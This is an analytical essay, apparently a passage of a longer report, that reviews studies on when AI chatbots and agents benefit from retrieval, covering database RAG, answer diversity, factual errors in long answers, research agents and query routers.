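Accurate sources can also mislead. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its 2026 benchmark, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the responses to 22 of the questions by hand. None of the chatbots repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions, but some gave outdated policies or figures as current, and several presented rules from one of the UK's four nations as if they applied across the UK. A page about those rules can be accurate for the place and year it was written for, but the search may have no information about where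 the asker lives.

More credible sources would solve only part of the problem, because a system can still misreport a good page. Xu and colleagues scored the credibility of websites from 0 to 1, using ratings by experts and the public. The sites that AI Overviews cited averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary results on the same page. But the credibility of the sources had little to do with whether they supported the claims.

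### Asking a database

The question "What is the average number of total goals scored across all World Cups?" has a single answer, but there may be no page that states it. The system has to find the total for every tournament and then average them. Standard document search is badly suited to this because it returns a fixed number of passages, which may not cover every tournament. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) proposes searching repeatedly until the evidence is complete. Another approach is to turn the documents into a database before anyone asks a question.

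Koshorek, Granot and colleagues (2025) at AI21 Labs, the company behind MRKL, tested this in *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions*. They used the World Cup question with 22 Wikipedia pages, one for each tournament from 1930 to 2022, and removed each page's summary table. Document search found the totals for only 13 tournaments, and the model gave an average of 133.8 goals. Another system, which put as much of the pages into the prompt as would fit, covered eight tournaments and gave 119.25. The correct average is 123.64. Both models divided correctly, so a calculator would not have helped.

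Their database system works as follows:

1. A language model reads 12 sample documents and 10 sample questions and writes a schema, which is a list of the attributes to record, such as a hotel's city and guest rating.
2. The model reads every document and fills in one row of a table for each.
3. When a question arrives, the model translates it into SQL, the standard language for querying databases.
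4. The database runs the query over all the rows, and the model turns the result into an answer.

The table shows the share of answers that a language model judged correct on questions that require combining or comparing records. The researchers also tested the system with a schema they had prepared themselves.

| Documents | Document search | Database, researchers' schema | Database, model's schema |
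|---|---|---|---|
| 350 invented hotel pages | 0.331 | 0.899 | 0.518 |
| 22 World Cup pages | 0.676 | 0.856 | 0.769 |
| Company financial reports | 0.598 | 0.725 | 0.234 |

With a good schema, the database did better every time, and the gap was widest on the hotels. But the hotel test favours databases because the researchers generated the pages from database records, and real documents fit a table less neatly. On the financial reports, the database did much worse than document search when it used the model's own schema.

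The schema often failed because it left out an attribute that a question needed or described one too vaguely. For capital expenditure, the description did not specify a unit, so the database stored both one million and one billion as 1. A query comparing companies with those values would run without an error but return a meaningless result. Even with the researchers' schema, the system sometimes recorded a wrong value or wrote the wrong SQL. Koshorek and colleagues consider a hand-made schema practical because theirs took only a few hours, but whoever makes one has to guess what people will ask.

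OpenAI's o3 got 71% of the World Cup questions right with no documents, slightly more than it did with document search. The comparison is not quite fair, because in the search test o3 was instructed to ignore what it already knew. But it shows that an incomplete set of passages can be worse than none when a model knows the subject well. On the invented hotels, which it could not have learned about in training, o3 scored 5% without documents.

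Whether a database or a set of documents gives more correct answers depends on the question. *Learning to Route* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 500 questions from each of three collections, two about company finances and one of general knowledge. The database answered more of the financial questions correctly, 15.0% against 10.0% on one collection and 4.0% against 2.8% on the other. Documents did better on general knowledge, with 23.6% correct against 18.8%. The database suited questions about numbers, while documents suited descriptive ones. Each source also answered some questions that the other missed, so the researchers built a router to choose between them.

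Bai and colleagues' results only partly support their argument that giving the model both sources at once adds noise. Using both lowered accuracy only on one financial collection, from 4.0% to 3.0%, and raised it to 19.0% on the other and to 28.0% on general knowledge. These figures come from a small model and a simple keyword search, and all are so low that they are a poor guide to how a well-built system would perform.

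A register of births would be the ideal database for finding the harbour official's birthday. A query would return a single row containing the date, with no nearby paragraph to confuse it with. But if the query returned nothing, the system could not distinguish an unregistered birth from one recorded under a different spelling.

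## Whether open-ended questions do better without retrieval

The rule's third premise is that a model can answer open-ended questions almost as well without retrieval. Its answers might even be better, because a model that has just read a few web pages may repeat their recommendations instead of drawing on everything it learned in training. But most advice also contains facts, which the model can get wrong.

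### Ten answers from the same pages

Hu and colleagues tested whether retrieval makes answers more alike as part of their work on DIVERGE, the system that searches for different viewpoints. They took 100 questions from Infinity-Chat and 100 from IssueBench, a collection of prompts about political and social issues such as free speech. Four models answered each question ten times without retrieval and ten times using ordinary RAG with five retrieved passages.

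To measure variety, Hu and colleagues turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the distance between every pair of answers to the same question. A score of 0 means all ten answers have the same meaning. The table also includes a version of RAG that shuffles the passages each time.

| Model | Infinity-Chat, no search | Infinity-Chat, RAG | Infinity-Chat, RAG shuffled | IssueBench, no search | IssueBench, RAG | IssueBench, RAG shuffled |
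|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.139 | 0.089 | 0.109 | 0.191 | 0.118 | 0.152 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.136 | 0.078 | 0.106 | 0.172 | 0.087 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.100 | 0.106 | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.126 | 0.151 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.096 | 0.107 | 0.119 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.152 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that ordinary RAG reduces diversity. That is clearly true of GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, whose scores fell by 36 to 49%. The two GPT-5 models' scores hardly changed, and three of the four rose slightly.

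The paper's headline scores make the results look more confusing than they are because they combine diversity with quality. For each question, Hu and colleagues rescaled both measures so that the worst method got 0 and the best got 1, then took the harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low. On Infinity-Chat, adding RAG lowered this combined score from 0.362 to 0.079 for GPT-OSS-120B but raised it from 0.094 to 0.148 for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 without search had the highest average quality of any method and the lowest diversity. A method with a rescaled quality of 1 and a diversity of 0.05 gets 2 × 1 × 0.05 ÷ 1.05, or about 0.10, so a tiny gain in diversity can raise the combined score a lot.

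Shuffling the passages increased diversity for every model on both sets of questions. With shuffling, both GPT-5 models gave more varied answers than they did without search, while the other two models recovered only part of the diversity they had lost with search. So some of the similarity between answers probably comes from giving a model the same passages in the same order ten times, which a designer can easily avoid.

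The quality scores support the premise more directly. In seven of the eight comparisons, answers with ordinary RAG scored slightly lower than answers without search, for example 4.45 against 4.59 out of 5 for GPT-5.1 on Infinity-Chat. However, a language model gave these scores, and Hu and colleagues checked them against people's ratings of how good the answers were, not against the facts. Jiang and colleagues, who collected those ratings, found that model judges agree with people less when the answers are of similar quality. A difference of 0.14 points between two good answers is therefore weak evidence about which one is more accurate.

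### Searching one viewpoint at a time

DIVERGE tries to get the benefits of search without the repetition. It works as follows:

1. The system searches the web and answers the question as ordinary RAG would.
2. The model summarises the viewpoints in that answer.
3. It proposes a viewpoint that no answer has covered yet, and writes a new search query for it.
4. The system ranks the results by relevance, marking down passages that resemble ones it has already used.
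5. The model writes an answer from the new viewpoint and revises it to make sure that it still addresses the question.
6. The system stores the viewpoint and the passages, and repeats steps 3 to 5 until it has ten answers.

A web developer with ten years' experience who asks how to improve might get one answer about learning new tools and another about mentoring junior colleagues. DIVERGE's answers were roughly twice as varied as unaided ones, and their average quality was less than 2% lower. Quality dropped noticeably when Hu and colleagues removed the search step with GPT-5-mini. Perhaps a model needs evidence more when it argues for a less familiar viewpoint.

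But a strong model can produce much of this variety without search. Hu and colleagues also tried prompting the model for ten candidate answers at once, with a probability for each. With GPT-5.1 on IssueBench, this prompt scored 0.312 for diversity and 4.80 for quality, while DIVERGE scored 0.293 and 4.85. Averaged over GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, the prompt cost about 1 cent and took 38 seconds per question, while DIVERGE cost about 18 cents and took 31 minutes with its requests running one at a time. The prompt worked less well with weaker models. On Infinity-Chat, GPT-5-mini's quality was 3.60 with the prompt and 4.34 with DIVERGE.

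If only variety mattered, the premise that open-ended questions do better without retrieval would look reasonable for the strongest models. Retrieval can reduce or increase variety, and changing the prompt may work as well as adding or removing retrieval.

### Models repeat themselves without search

Jiang and colleagues found that a model's unaided answers to an open-ended question are usually similar, although the case for leaving such questions to the model assumes that they vary. They had each of 25 models answer 100 queries from Infinity-Chat 50 times, with settings that encourage variety. The average similarity between a model's answers to the same query was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, where 1 means the same. A sampling method designed to increase diversity helped somewhat, but 61% of pairs of answers still scored above 0.8.

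Different models also gave similar answers, with an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 for each pair. Most of the 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time fell into two groups, a larger one that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success. Asking a second model may therefore add less than expected.

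These similarity scores are hard to interpret on their own. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated questions score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two answers to the same question share a subject and much of their vocabulary. A fairer baseline would be how similar the answers are when 50 people respond to the same question. Many of the queries were requests for creative writing, where a search is unlikely to help much.

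Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, used tasks with a known range of answers. Mathematicians have published at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The researchers asked each of the leading models they tested for a proof ten times, and each gave only Euclid's. When they asked models 100 times to write about a famous physicist, the models named only about 6% of the people on the corresponding Wikipedia page, most often Einstein.

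Euclid's proof is a fine choice for a student who needs only one. A narrow range of answers matters more when someone wants alternatives, or when millions of people ask the same question and all hear about Einstein. Retrieval could help because a search can find a list of physicists, but only if the system uses more than the first name on it.

### More facts, but not necessarily more advice

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) found in *What and Whose Knowledge?* that retrieval makes answers more varied. They tested 27 models on 155 topics, including the Berlin Wall, K-pop and nuclear weapons. For each topic, every model answered 200 prompts, such as a request for an essay, both with and without retrieval. Another model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and a program grouped claims with the same meaning.

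Their measure of variety is called Hill–Shannon diversity. If $p_i$ is the share of claims in group $i$, it is

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

The result, $D$, is an effective number of claims. If a model makes 100 different claims equally often, $D$ is 100. If it makes three, with shares of 50%, 25% and 25%, $D$ is about 2.8, because one claim is more common than the others. Longer samples include more of the rare claims, so Wright and colleagues also cut the samples down to make them comparable.

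Without retrieval, the average was about 940, and retrieval raised it by about 657, or 70%. The top 40 Google results for each topic were more varied than any model's answers, averaging 3,110 against 2,621 for GPT-5, the model with the most varied answers. Retrieval helped more for countries with more varied search results.

This seems to contradict Hu and colleagues, but the two studies differed in at least three ways. First, Wright and colleagues used 200 different prompts per topic, matched passages to each prompt and shuffled many of the passages. Hu and colleagues repeated one question ten times, and their results improved when they, too, shuffled the passages.

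The second difference is the measure, because comparing whole answers by similarity can miss differences in content. Wright and colleagues point out that a sentence calling Claude Shannon the father of information theory and one denying that he was have a similarity of 0.94. When they measured their own responses by similarity instead of by claims, retrieval no longer showed a benefit.

Hu and colleagues also counted claims, and by that measure ordinary RAG still reduced variety in six of eight comparisons. But they counted only claims that completely answered the question, and told the model extracting them to leave out supporting evidence and examples, while Wright and colleagues counted every relevant claim. Suppose ten answers about a neighbour's hedge all recommend complaining to the council, but each gives different details about fees, heights and fines. Hu and colleagues would count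 one claim where Wright and colleagues would count many. Retrieval may well add facts to an answer without adding new recommendations.

Wright and colleagues did not check whether the claims were true, so invented facts also raise the diversity score, and more claims are not always better. They found that small models produced more varied claims than large ones. They attribute this to large models memorising more, but some of the extra variety could be mistakes.

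### An answer about a hedge, claim by claim

Suppose someone asks how to settle a dispute over a neighbour's tall hedge, and a model answers without searching. The table lists the seven sentences of a made-up example of such an answer and compares the facts in them with the British government's guide to high hedges.

| Sentence in the answer | Kind | Does it need checking? |
|---|---|---|
| Talk to your neighbour before you complain to anyone. | Advice | No |
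| Neighbours usually agree to a trim if you ask politely. | Fact | Yes, but there may be no source, so the model should leave it out |
| If talking fails, try mediation. | Advice | No |
| The council can act if the hedge is more than 2 metres tall. | Fact | Yes. It is incomplete, since the hedge must also be mostly evergreen or semi-evergreen and have at least two trees or shrubs in a line |
| You will get your fee back if the council agrees with you. | Fact | Yes. It is wrong, because councils don't usually refund the fee |
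| The council can order your neighbour to remove the hedge. | Fact | Yes. It is wrong |
| If your neighbour ignores the council's order, the fine can be up to £1,000. | Fact | Yes. It is correct |

The question is open-ended, but five of the seven sentences state facts. The two false ones could lead someone to pay a fee hoping for an outcome the council can't deliver.

The labels follow a rule from *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a study of how models handle questions that their sources only partly cover. Under that rule, advice counts as a claim only if it states a fact. Changing "may" to "will" creates a new claim, and a claim still counts if it follows "I don't know, but". *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of the AI answers on Reddit, counts all advice as claims, which suits its purpose of checking whether the Reddit comments support what the answer attributes to them.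 A comment can confirm that somebody recommended mediation, but not that mediation is the right choice for this reader.

Advice can also depend on facts it doesn't state. For example, advice to try mediation is of little use where no mediator is available. Splitting an answer into claims misses such facts because it finds only those the answer states.

### Factual errors in long answers

An answer with more claims has more chances to contain an error. If each claim has a 4% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with 10 claims has a 34% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.96¹⁰). With 40 claims, the chance is 80%.

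*AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial tasks, found that about 4% of claims by the model Kimi K3 were false or impossible to verify, whether the answer was short or long. Longer answers were therefore more likely to contain at least one such claim. This happened in 43% of answers in the quarter with the fewest claims and 81% in the quarter with the most. Across the test's 18 set-ups, the worst-affected tenth of questions accounted for 38% to 93% of these claims, depending on the set-up, so checking a few answers carefully could catch a large share.

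The obscurity of the subject matters as well as the length. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) describes an audit of 20,092 claims in encyclopedia articles that language models wrote from memory. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims the auditors could confirm fell from 94% to 56%. The share they could refute stayed below 2%, so nearly all of the drop came from an increase in claims they could neither confirm nor refute.

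*LLMPEDIA* takes this to mean that the models did not invent more on obscure subjects, and that there was too little outside evidence to check their claims. This is too generous to the models. An invented date of birth for the harbour official would also be classed as unverifiable, since no page contradicts it. The audit can't show how many of the unverifiable claims were true, and looking them up wouldn't help much.

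*HalluHard* (2026) is the most direct test of whether retrieval reduces errors in long answers. It contains 950 conversations about law, medicine, research and coding, each with several turns, so an early mistake can affect later answers. An automated judge read the full text of the sources that the models cited. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the end of 2025, made unsupported or false claims in about 60% of cases without web search and in just over 30% with it.

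The benchmark's makers designed it to be hard, so neither rate applies to everyday advice. But halving the rate is a large benefit and strong evidence against the premise for questions of this kind. It also fits the gains Ajayi and colleagues found when they gave models World Bank reports for explanations that combine several claims.

Ceron and colleagues found much less benefit from search. They tested three models from 2026 and measured the share of claims in an answer that a fact-checking program could support. With search, the share rose from 0.890 to 0.896 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.867 to 0.916 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but fell from 0.878 to 0.852 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They ran this test only on factoid queries, so the results are not direct evidence about open-ended ones. The models already did fairly well on these queries without search, which left less room for it to help.

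For analytical queries, Ceron and colleagues tested other properties of the answers, including whether responses that gave guidance also gave suitable warnings and referrals to professionals. Responses failed this test for 21.3% of analytical queries and 7.3% of factoid ones. Search lowered the failure rate across both kinds of query only from 16.0% to 13.9%. A page about tax law may supply the correct rate, but the model still has to refer the reader to an accountant when one is needed.

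### Research agents

Research agents plan a series of searches, read the results and write a long report with citations, but they still make many mistakes. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from DRACO, a test with 100 tasks based on real requests to the search company Perplexity. The best agent scored 68% for factual accuracy and 65% for citation quality.

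*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) reports that the cited sources did not support 10 to 20% of the claims in investment reports. One report stated that the British competition regulator closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. The government page it cited gives the date as 3 November. Another report gave the correct price for a company takeover but linked to a page that had never existed.

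Errors like these can arise after the search has succeeded. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced mistakes through systems in which several agents pass information to one another. In one system, AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports arose in the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others. About 31% of those were invented claims, and the rest were citation problems, such as a missing source. Checking the final text is therefore useful even if every search found good pages.

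Searching is also harder when the research is open-ended. In *SAGE*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six research agents on 1,200 questions about scientific papers. Half had a single paper as the answer, which the agent had to identify from clues such as its year, figures and the papers it cited. The other half were open-ended requests for background reading on a project. GPT-5 did best on both, naming the right paper 71.7% of the time and scoring 26.3% on the open-ended requests.

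The two scores are not comparable, because an open-ended request had about 13 correct papers on average. The two most relevant papers counted double, so the maximum for a list of 13 would be 15 points. An agent that found one of the top two and two of the others would get 4 points, or 27%, though those three papers might be a decent start for a researcher. The lists were also narrow, since they came from pairs of related papers and the works that both papers cite. GPT-5 gave about 29 references per request, and some that earned no points may have been good suggestions.

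Still, a stricter or looser list wouldn't explain one weakness the study found. Hu, Zhao and colleagues added keywords and publication details to each paper in a fixed collection to make the papers easier to find. With a simple keyword search, this raised the score of DR Tulu, an open-source agent, from 75.8% to 84.0% on single-paper questions, but only from 25.5% to 27.3% on open-ended ones. They suggest that the agent kept looking in the same part of the collection because its searches were too alike. DIVERGE addresses a similar problem by writing a new query for each viewpoint.

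*SAGE* measures whether agents find the right papers, not whether they describe them correctly, so it provides no evidence about factual errors. It does suggest that a single search is a poor alternative to skipping retrieval on an open-ended question, because the system needs several different searches. Retrieval therefore takes more work in the cases where the rule would skip it.

### Whether to route the question or the claim

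The hedge example strengthens the case for splitting a draft answer into claims and looking up only the factual ones, since the system then doesn't have to decide whether the whole question is open-ended. Some systems already mix retrieval and generation within an answer. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) sorts the claims in chatbots' responses by whether they rest on search results or on the model's own knowledge, and finds both.

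Routing claims needn't require many searches for everyday advice. One page could contain most of the facts about the hedge, so a single search might be enough. Grouping claims by the source likely to cover them would make more sense than searching for each one separately.

Checking every claim in a specialist report may be impractical. *DeepFact* (2026) tried to verify reports by research agents against the published literature. Some claims would have taken hours each to check, and even experts with doctorates were slower and made more mistakes just outside their speciality. A system would have to choose which claims to check, for example by giving priority to those that would harm the reader most if they were wrong.

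A more basic problem is that checking a draft can't find what the draft leaves out. If the model suggests only a friendly chat and mediation, a check will find no false claims, but the reader won't learn that the council can order a neighbour to cut back a hedge. Only a search on the original question would reveal that. But Hu and colleagues found that some models give less varied answers when they search first.

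One way around this is to draft first, then search for both the facts in the draft and important points it missed. Other systems search partway through writing. Either way, it is better to decide what to verify claim by claim, but the question still matters for deciding what to look for and for recognizing when there is nothing to verify. For example, a request for a metaphor about time contains no facts worth checking, so the model can answer it without retrieval.

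## What routers gain by sorting questions by type

Most routers choose a single path for the whole question. Researchers usually build them as follows:

1. They take questions with known answers and run each one through every path, such as the model alone, a single search and a series of searches.
2. They label each question with the path that worked best.
3. They train a classifier to predict that label from the question, and sometimes from the documents too.

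Researchers test the router on new questions and compare it with always retrieving, never retrieving, and an oracle router that picks the best path every time.

The labels depend on what researchers do when several paths answer a question correctly or none does. When several succeed, *Adaptive-RAG* (Jeong, Baek and colleagues, 2024) labels the question with the simplest, so its router learns to avoid unnecessary searches. *RAGRouter-Bench* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) chooses the path whose correct answer is closest to the reference, regardless of the resources that path used. When every path fails, *Adaptive-RAG* labels the question according to whether its dataset was designed for one search or several, while *RAGRouter-Bench* labels it "cannot answer", which makes abstention one of the options.

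An oracle can score far higher than any real router. Suppose two paths each guess independently at a yes-or-no question. At least one of them is right 75% of the time, so the oracle scores 75%. A router without access to the answers still scores 50%.

### When a search is worth its cost

Let $p_r$ be the probability that path $r$ answers a question correctly, $V$ the value of a right answer, $L$ the loss from a wrong one, and $c_r$ the cost of the path. The path is then worth

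$$U_r = p_r V - (1 - p_r) L - c_r$$

and the router should pick the path with the highest value. If the model alone costs nothing, lookup is the better choice when

$$(p_{\text{lookup}} - p_{\text{alone}})(V + L) > c_{\text{lookup}}$$

In an invented example, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and using retrieval subtracts 0.1. The model gets Claude Shannon's birthday right 95% of the time alone and 97% with retrieval. For the birthday of one of Shannon's lesser-known colleagues, the figures are 50% and 90%.

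| Question | Model alone | Lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon's birthday | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 0.97 − 0.03 − 0.10 = 0.84 |
| The colleague's birthday | 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 | 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.70 |

Both questions have a single answer, but the model should answer the one about Shannon without lookup and look up the one about the colleague. So this property alone doesn't determine the route. Here, lookup is worthwhile only if it is more than 5 percentage points more accurate. That threshold depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty for a wrong date were 9 instead of 1, even Shannon's birthday would be worth looking up, with a score of 0.60 against 0.50 for answering without lookup.

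Suppose users ask these two kinds of question equally often. Looking everything up is worth 0.77 per question on average, and a perfect router is worth 0.80. The perfect router gives slightly fewer correct answers, 92.5% instead of 93.5%, and is worth more only because it makes half as many searches.

An imperfect router can easily lose that advantage. Skipping the search for the colleague lowers the value by 0.70, while an unnecessary search for Shannon lowers it by only 0.06. A router that misroutes 10% of each kind of question is worth about 0.76, less than having no router. It would have to choose correctly about 92% of the time to do as well as having none.

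Real models show the same pattern. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two models with and without retrieval in *mmRAG*, using questions from six collections. On trivia questions, the large model GLM-4-Plus got 62.4% exactly right without retrieval. Every retriever they tried lowered that figure, and even an oracle retriever, which always returned the passages rated most relevant, lowered it to 57.7%. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters got 40.6% without retrieval and 50.9% with the oracle retriever. The test had only about 230 trivia questions, so the exact differences are uncertain, but whether retrieval helps on the same determinate questions seems to depend on the model.

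### Sorting by the number of searches

The router in *Adaptive-RAG* sorts questions by how complex they are. "Paris is the capital of what?" needs no search. Finding out when the people who captured Malakoff came to the region around Philipsburg takes four steps of reasoning. A small language model reads the question and chooses between no search, one search, and a series of searches with reasoning in between.

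Jeong and colleagues tested the router on 500 questions from each of six collections. The table shows the results with GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. F1 measures word overlap with the reference answer, and the times are relative to a single search.

| Path | F1 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 48.6 | 0.71 |
| One search | 47.0 | 1.00 |
| Series of searches | 50.9 | 3.33 |
| Router | 50.9 | 1.46 |
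| Oracle router | 62.8 | 1.03 |

The router matched the series of searches and took less than half as long. With two smaller answering models, it scored 1.5 to 1.9 points lower than the series of searches and took 41 to 53% as long.

Its classifier was not very accurate. With the smallest answering model, it picked the labelled path for 54.5% of questions overall, and for only 30.5% of those that needed no retrieval. It sent most of the others in that group to one or more searches. These unnecessary searches mostly wasted time and did little harm to the answers, probably because a question that is searched more than it needs usually still gets a right answer.

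Nearly all of the time saved came from deciding how much to search, and very little from deciding whether to search. The smallest model took 0.35 seconds to answer alone, 3.08 seconds with one search and 27.18 seconds with a series of searches. The router sent 53% of questions to a single search and only 8.6% to the model alone, which saved about 15 seconds per question compared with using a series of searches for everything. Sending the 8.6% to a single search instead would have reduced that saving by only about 0.2 seconds.

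All six collections consist of factual questions with short answers, so the rule would send every question to lookup. It doesn't determine how many searches to make, which was the choice that mattered most here.

### The same type of question in different documents

*RAGRouter-Bench* contains 7,727 questions about four sets of documents. They come in three types: factual questions, which one passage can answer; reasoning questions, which require connecting several facts; and summary questions, which draw on many sources. Wang and colleagues compared several ways of retrieving:

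- **Simple search** finds the passages closest in meaning to the question.
- **Graph search** first turns the documents into a network of people, places and things, and then follows the links from the ones named in the question.
- **Combined search** merges the results of simple and graph search.
- **Repeated search** retrieves, drafts an answer, evaluates it and searches again if necessary.

The table gives the percentage of factual questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly with each method.

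| Method | Wikipedia | Literature | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple search | 11.1 | 83.7 | 54.9 | 63.1 |
| Graph search | 90.2 | 70.7 | 61.6 | 55.0 |
| Combined search | 83.7 | 80.0 | 72.2 | 67.8 |
| Repeated search | 10.3 | 67.0 | 49.5 | 62.1 |

Simple search was the best method for factual questions about literature but almost useless for those about Wikipedia articles. Part of that gap may come from the factual Wikipedia questions, which Wang and colleagues had a language model write because the original collection had none. Those questions may happen to suit graph search. But the best method also differs between literature and law, where the gaps between methods are smaller, so knowing that a question is factual, or even that it has a single answer, isn't enough to choose a search method.

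This is unfortunate, because factual questions are easy to recognise. Bansal and Agarwal (2026), in *Lightweight Query Routing for Adaptive RAG*, trained simple classifiers to sort the same questions into the three types. The best one used only single words and pairs of words, and was right 93.2% of the time. Words such as "summarize" and "compare" often indicate the type.

Bansal and Agarwal estimate that routing with this classifier would save 28.1% of tokens compared with always using repeated search. They did not generate or grade any answers. The estimate assigns factual questions to simple search, reasoning questions to combined search and summaries to repeated search, which they acknowledge is a simplification. On the Wikipedia articles, factual questions would go to simple search, which gets nearly nine out of ten wrong.

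The saving is also doubtful. The estimate assumes that repeated search uses the most tokens, but in Wang and colleagues' measurements it used the fewest on three of the four sets of documents. For law, it used about 20,000 tokens per question, while simple search used 46,000. Even under the estimate's own assumptions, sending every question to simple search would save 60%, so a large saving doesn't show that the routing is good.

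Wang and colleagues gave their own routers information about the documents as well, such as how well connected the network is. On the Wikipedia articles, this raised the share of correct answers to 35.8%, from 26.4% with only one of the two kinds of information. Across all four sets, their best router got 43.7% right, compared with 39.1% for a random choice and 39.3% for the fixed method they call "best".

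That fixed method is simple search, which they chose because it was most often labelled as the best path, though it was not the method most often correct. If we weight their results by the number of questions in each set, always using combined search would get about 45.1% right, slightly more than the best router.

Combined search uses about three to four times as many tokens as a router, though. On the Wikipedia articles, combined search answered 38.6% of questions correctly with 22,000 tokens per question, and a router answered 35.0% correctly with 7,500. On law, combined search got 36.1% right with 230,000 tokens, and a router got 33.0% with 58,600. Whether the extra accuracy is worth the extra tokens depends on the values in the decision formula.

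A router's accuracy at picking the labelled path can be misleading too. With Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model than DeepSeek-V3, routers picked the labelled path up to 62.9% of the time, compared with 46.8% for DeepSeek-V3. The label was easier to predict because Llama failed on every path for most questions, so "cannot answer" was a safe guess. The best router still got only 27.4% of answers right, barely more than the 26.6% from choosing paths at random.

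### Points for numbers and explanations

The router that Bai and colleagues built to choose between a database and documents comes closer to routing by determinacy. A language model reads the question and awards points according to written rules:

- If the question asks for numbers, percentages, years or calculations, the database gets 3 points.
- If it contains "how", "why" or "where", or asks for an explanation, the documents get 3 points.
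- If it asks for a definition or general knowledge, the model alone gets 3 points.
- If it asks for both data and an explanation, using both sources gets 3 points.

The question goes to the path with the most points. These rules don't quite sort questions by whether they have a single answer, since they send "Where is the Colosseum?" to documents and a definition to the model alone. But anyone can read the rules and see why a question went where it did, which is not true of most trained classifiers.

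A second language model then rewrites the rules based on how they performed on 100 training questions. For TATQA, one of the two collections about company finances, it raised the score for using both sources to 7 points, and lowered the score for definitions to 2 because the model had done badly on them. For the other, it cut the score for using both sources to 1, so the best rules seem to depend on the documents even within one field.

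One question in TATQA asks for the 2019 carrying amount of a company's interest rate swaps, a kind of financial contract. With only the database, the system gave the right answer, 494 million. With both the database and the documents, it answered 2,763, apparently because the documents repeated the year-end date and led it to the wrong database entry. The router avoided this mistake because the question asks for a number.

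Such cases did not add up to a large gain. On TATQA, using both sources for every question gave correct answers 19.0% of the time, while the router gave correct answers 18.4% to 22.0% of the time, depending on which language model applied the rules. At best, the router answered 15 more questions correctly out of 500.

Applying the rules also takes time, and some comparable routers needed more than two seconds per question. Bai and colleagues reduced this time by storing each decision and reusing it for similar questions, which lowered the best TATQA result only from 22.0% to 21.8%. They store the choice of source rather than the answer, so a decision can be reused even when the answer changes. For example, revenue over the past seven days changes constantly, but the database remains the right place to look for it.

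### Choosing a source or a model

If a system has several collections of documents, searching only the right one can help it answer many more questions correctly. GLM-4-Plus answered 27.1% of WebQSP questions correctly when one common retriever searched all of *mmRAG*, and 37.2% when it searched only the part those questions came from.

A router has to predict which part that is. Xu and colleagues tried one router that compares the question with a description of each source, and another that uses a language model to rank the sources. The language model was better at putting a useful source first, but answers with either router were noticeably worse than with an oracle. The sources also overlap, so a question with one answer may have several suitable sources. About 69% of the WebQSP questions had relevant passages among the documents for Natural Questions.

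Routers can also choose which model writes the answer. RAGRouter, which is unrelated to the benchmark with a similar name, makes this choice after the search. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built it because retrieved documents can help one model and mislead another (*Query Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*). On one question, the same documents corrected a Qwen model's answer but led a Llama model to get wrong what it had previously answered correctly.

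RAGRouter represents the question and each model's knowledge as lists of numbers. It adjusts each model's list according to the documents and how well that model tends to use them, then picks the model whose list best matches the question's. Choosing among 15 models, it was correct 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for the best single model and 76.8% for an oracle. When GPT-4o chose the model instead, accuracy was 55.1%.

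The system can also use these scores to save time by choosing a faster model whenever its score is close enough to the best score. On TriviaQA, this was as accurate as the best single model and 0.76 seconds faster per question. The gains from routing depended on having several strong models to choose from. When the only options were models with up to about 3 billion parameters, RAGRouter beat the best model for each collection by just 0.7 points.

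A router can also have the model reason step by step, which would suit a question like how many divisors 196 has. Chen, Zheng and Cui (2025) report in *When and How to Augment Your Input* that a router with both this option and retrieval was more accurate and faster than earlier methods.

### Better answers or cheaper ones

The fairest baseline for a router is the best single path for all questions. The table shows how many points each router gained over that baseline, how many an oracle would have gained, and what the router cost.

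| Router | Router's gain | Oracle's gain | Router's cost compared with the fixed path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 44% of the time |
| Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 | −1.4 | 15.8 | 34% of the tokens on Wikipedia, 25% on law |
| Bai and colleagues, TATQA | −0.6 to 3.0 | 7.4 | About 75% of the tokens |
| Bai and colleagues, general knowledge | −3.8 to 2.2 | 11.8 | Not reported |
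| Zhang and colleagues, 15 models | 3.6 | 15.9 | Not reported for this result |

Only the choice among models clearly improved accuracy, and it captured less than a quarter of the oracle's gain. Every model received documents, so that choice didn't involve deciding whether to retrieve. The routers that chose how to retrieve mainly saved time or tokens, and they were usually about as accurate as the best fixed path or slightly less accurate. Those savings can still be worthwhile for a company that answers millions of questions a day.

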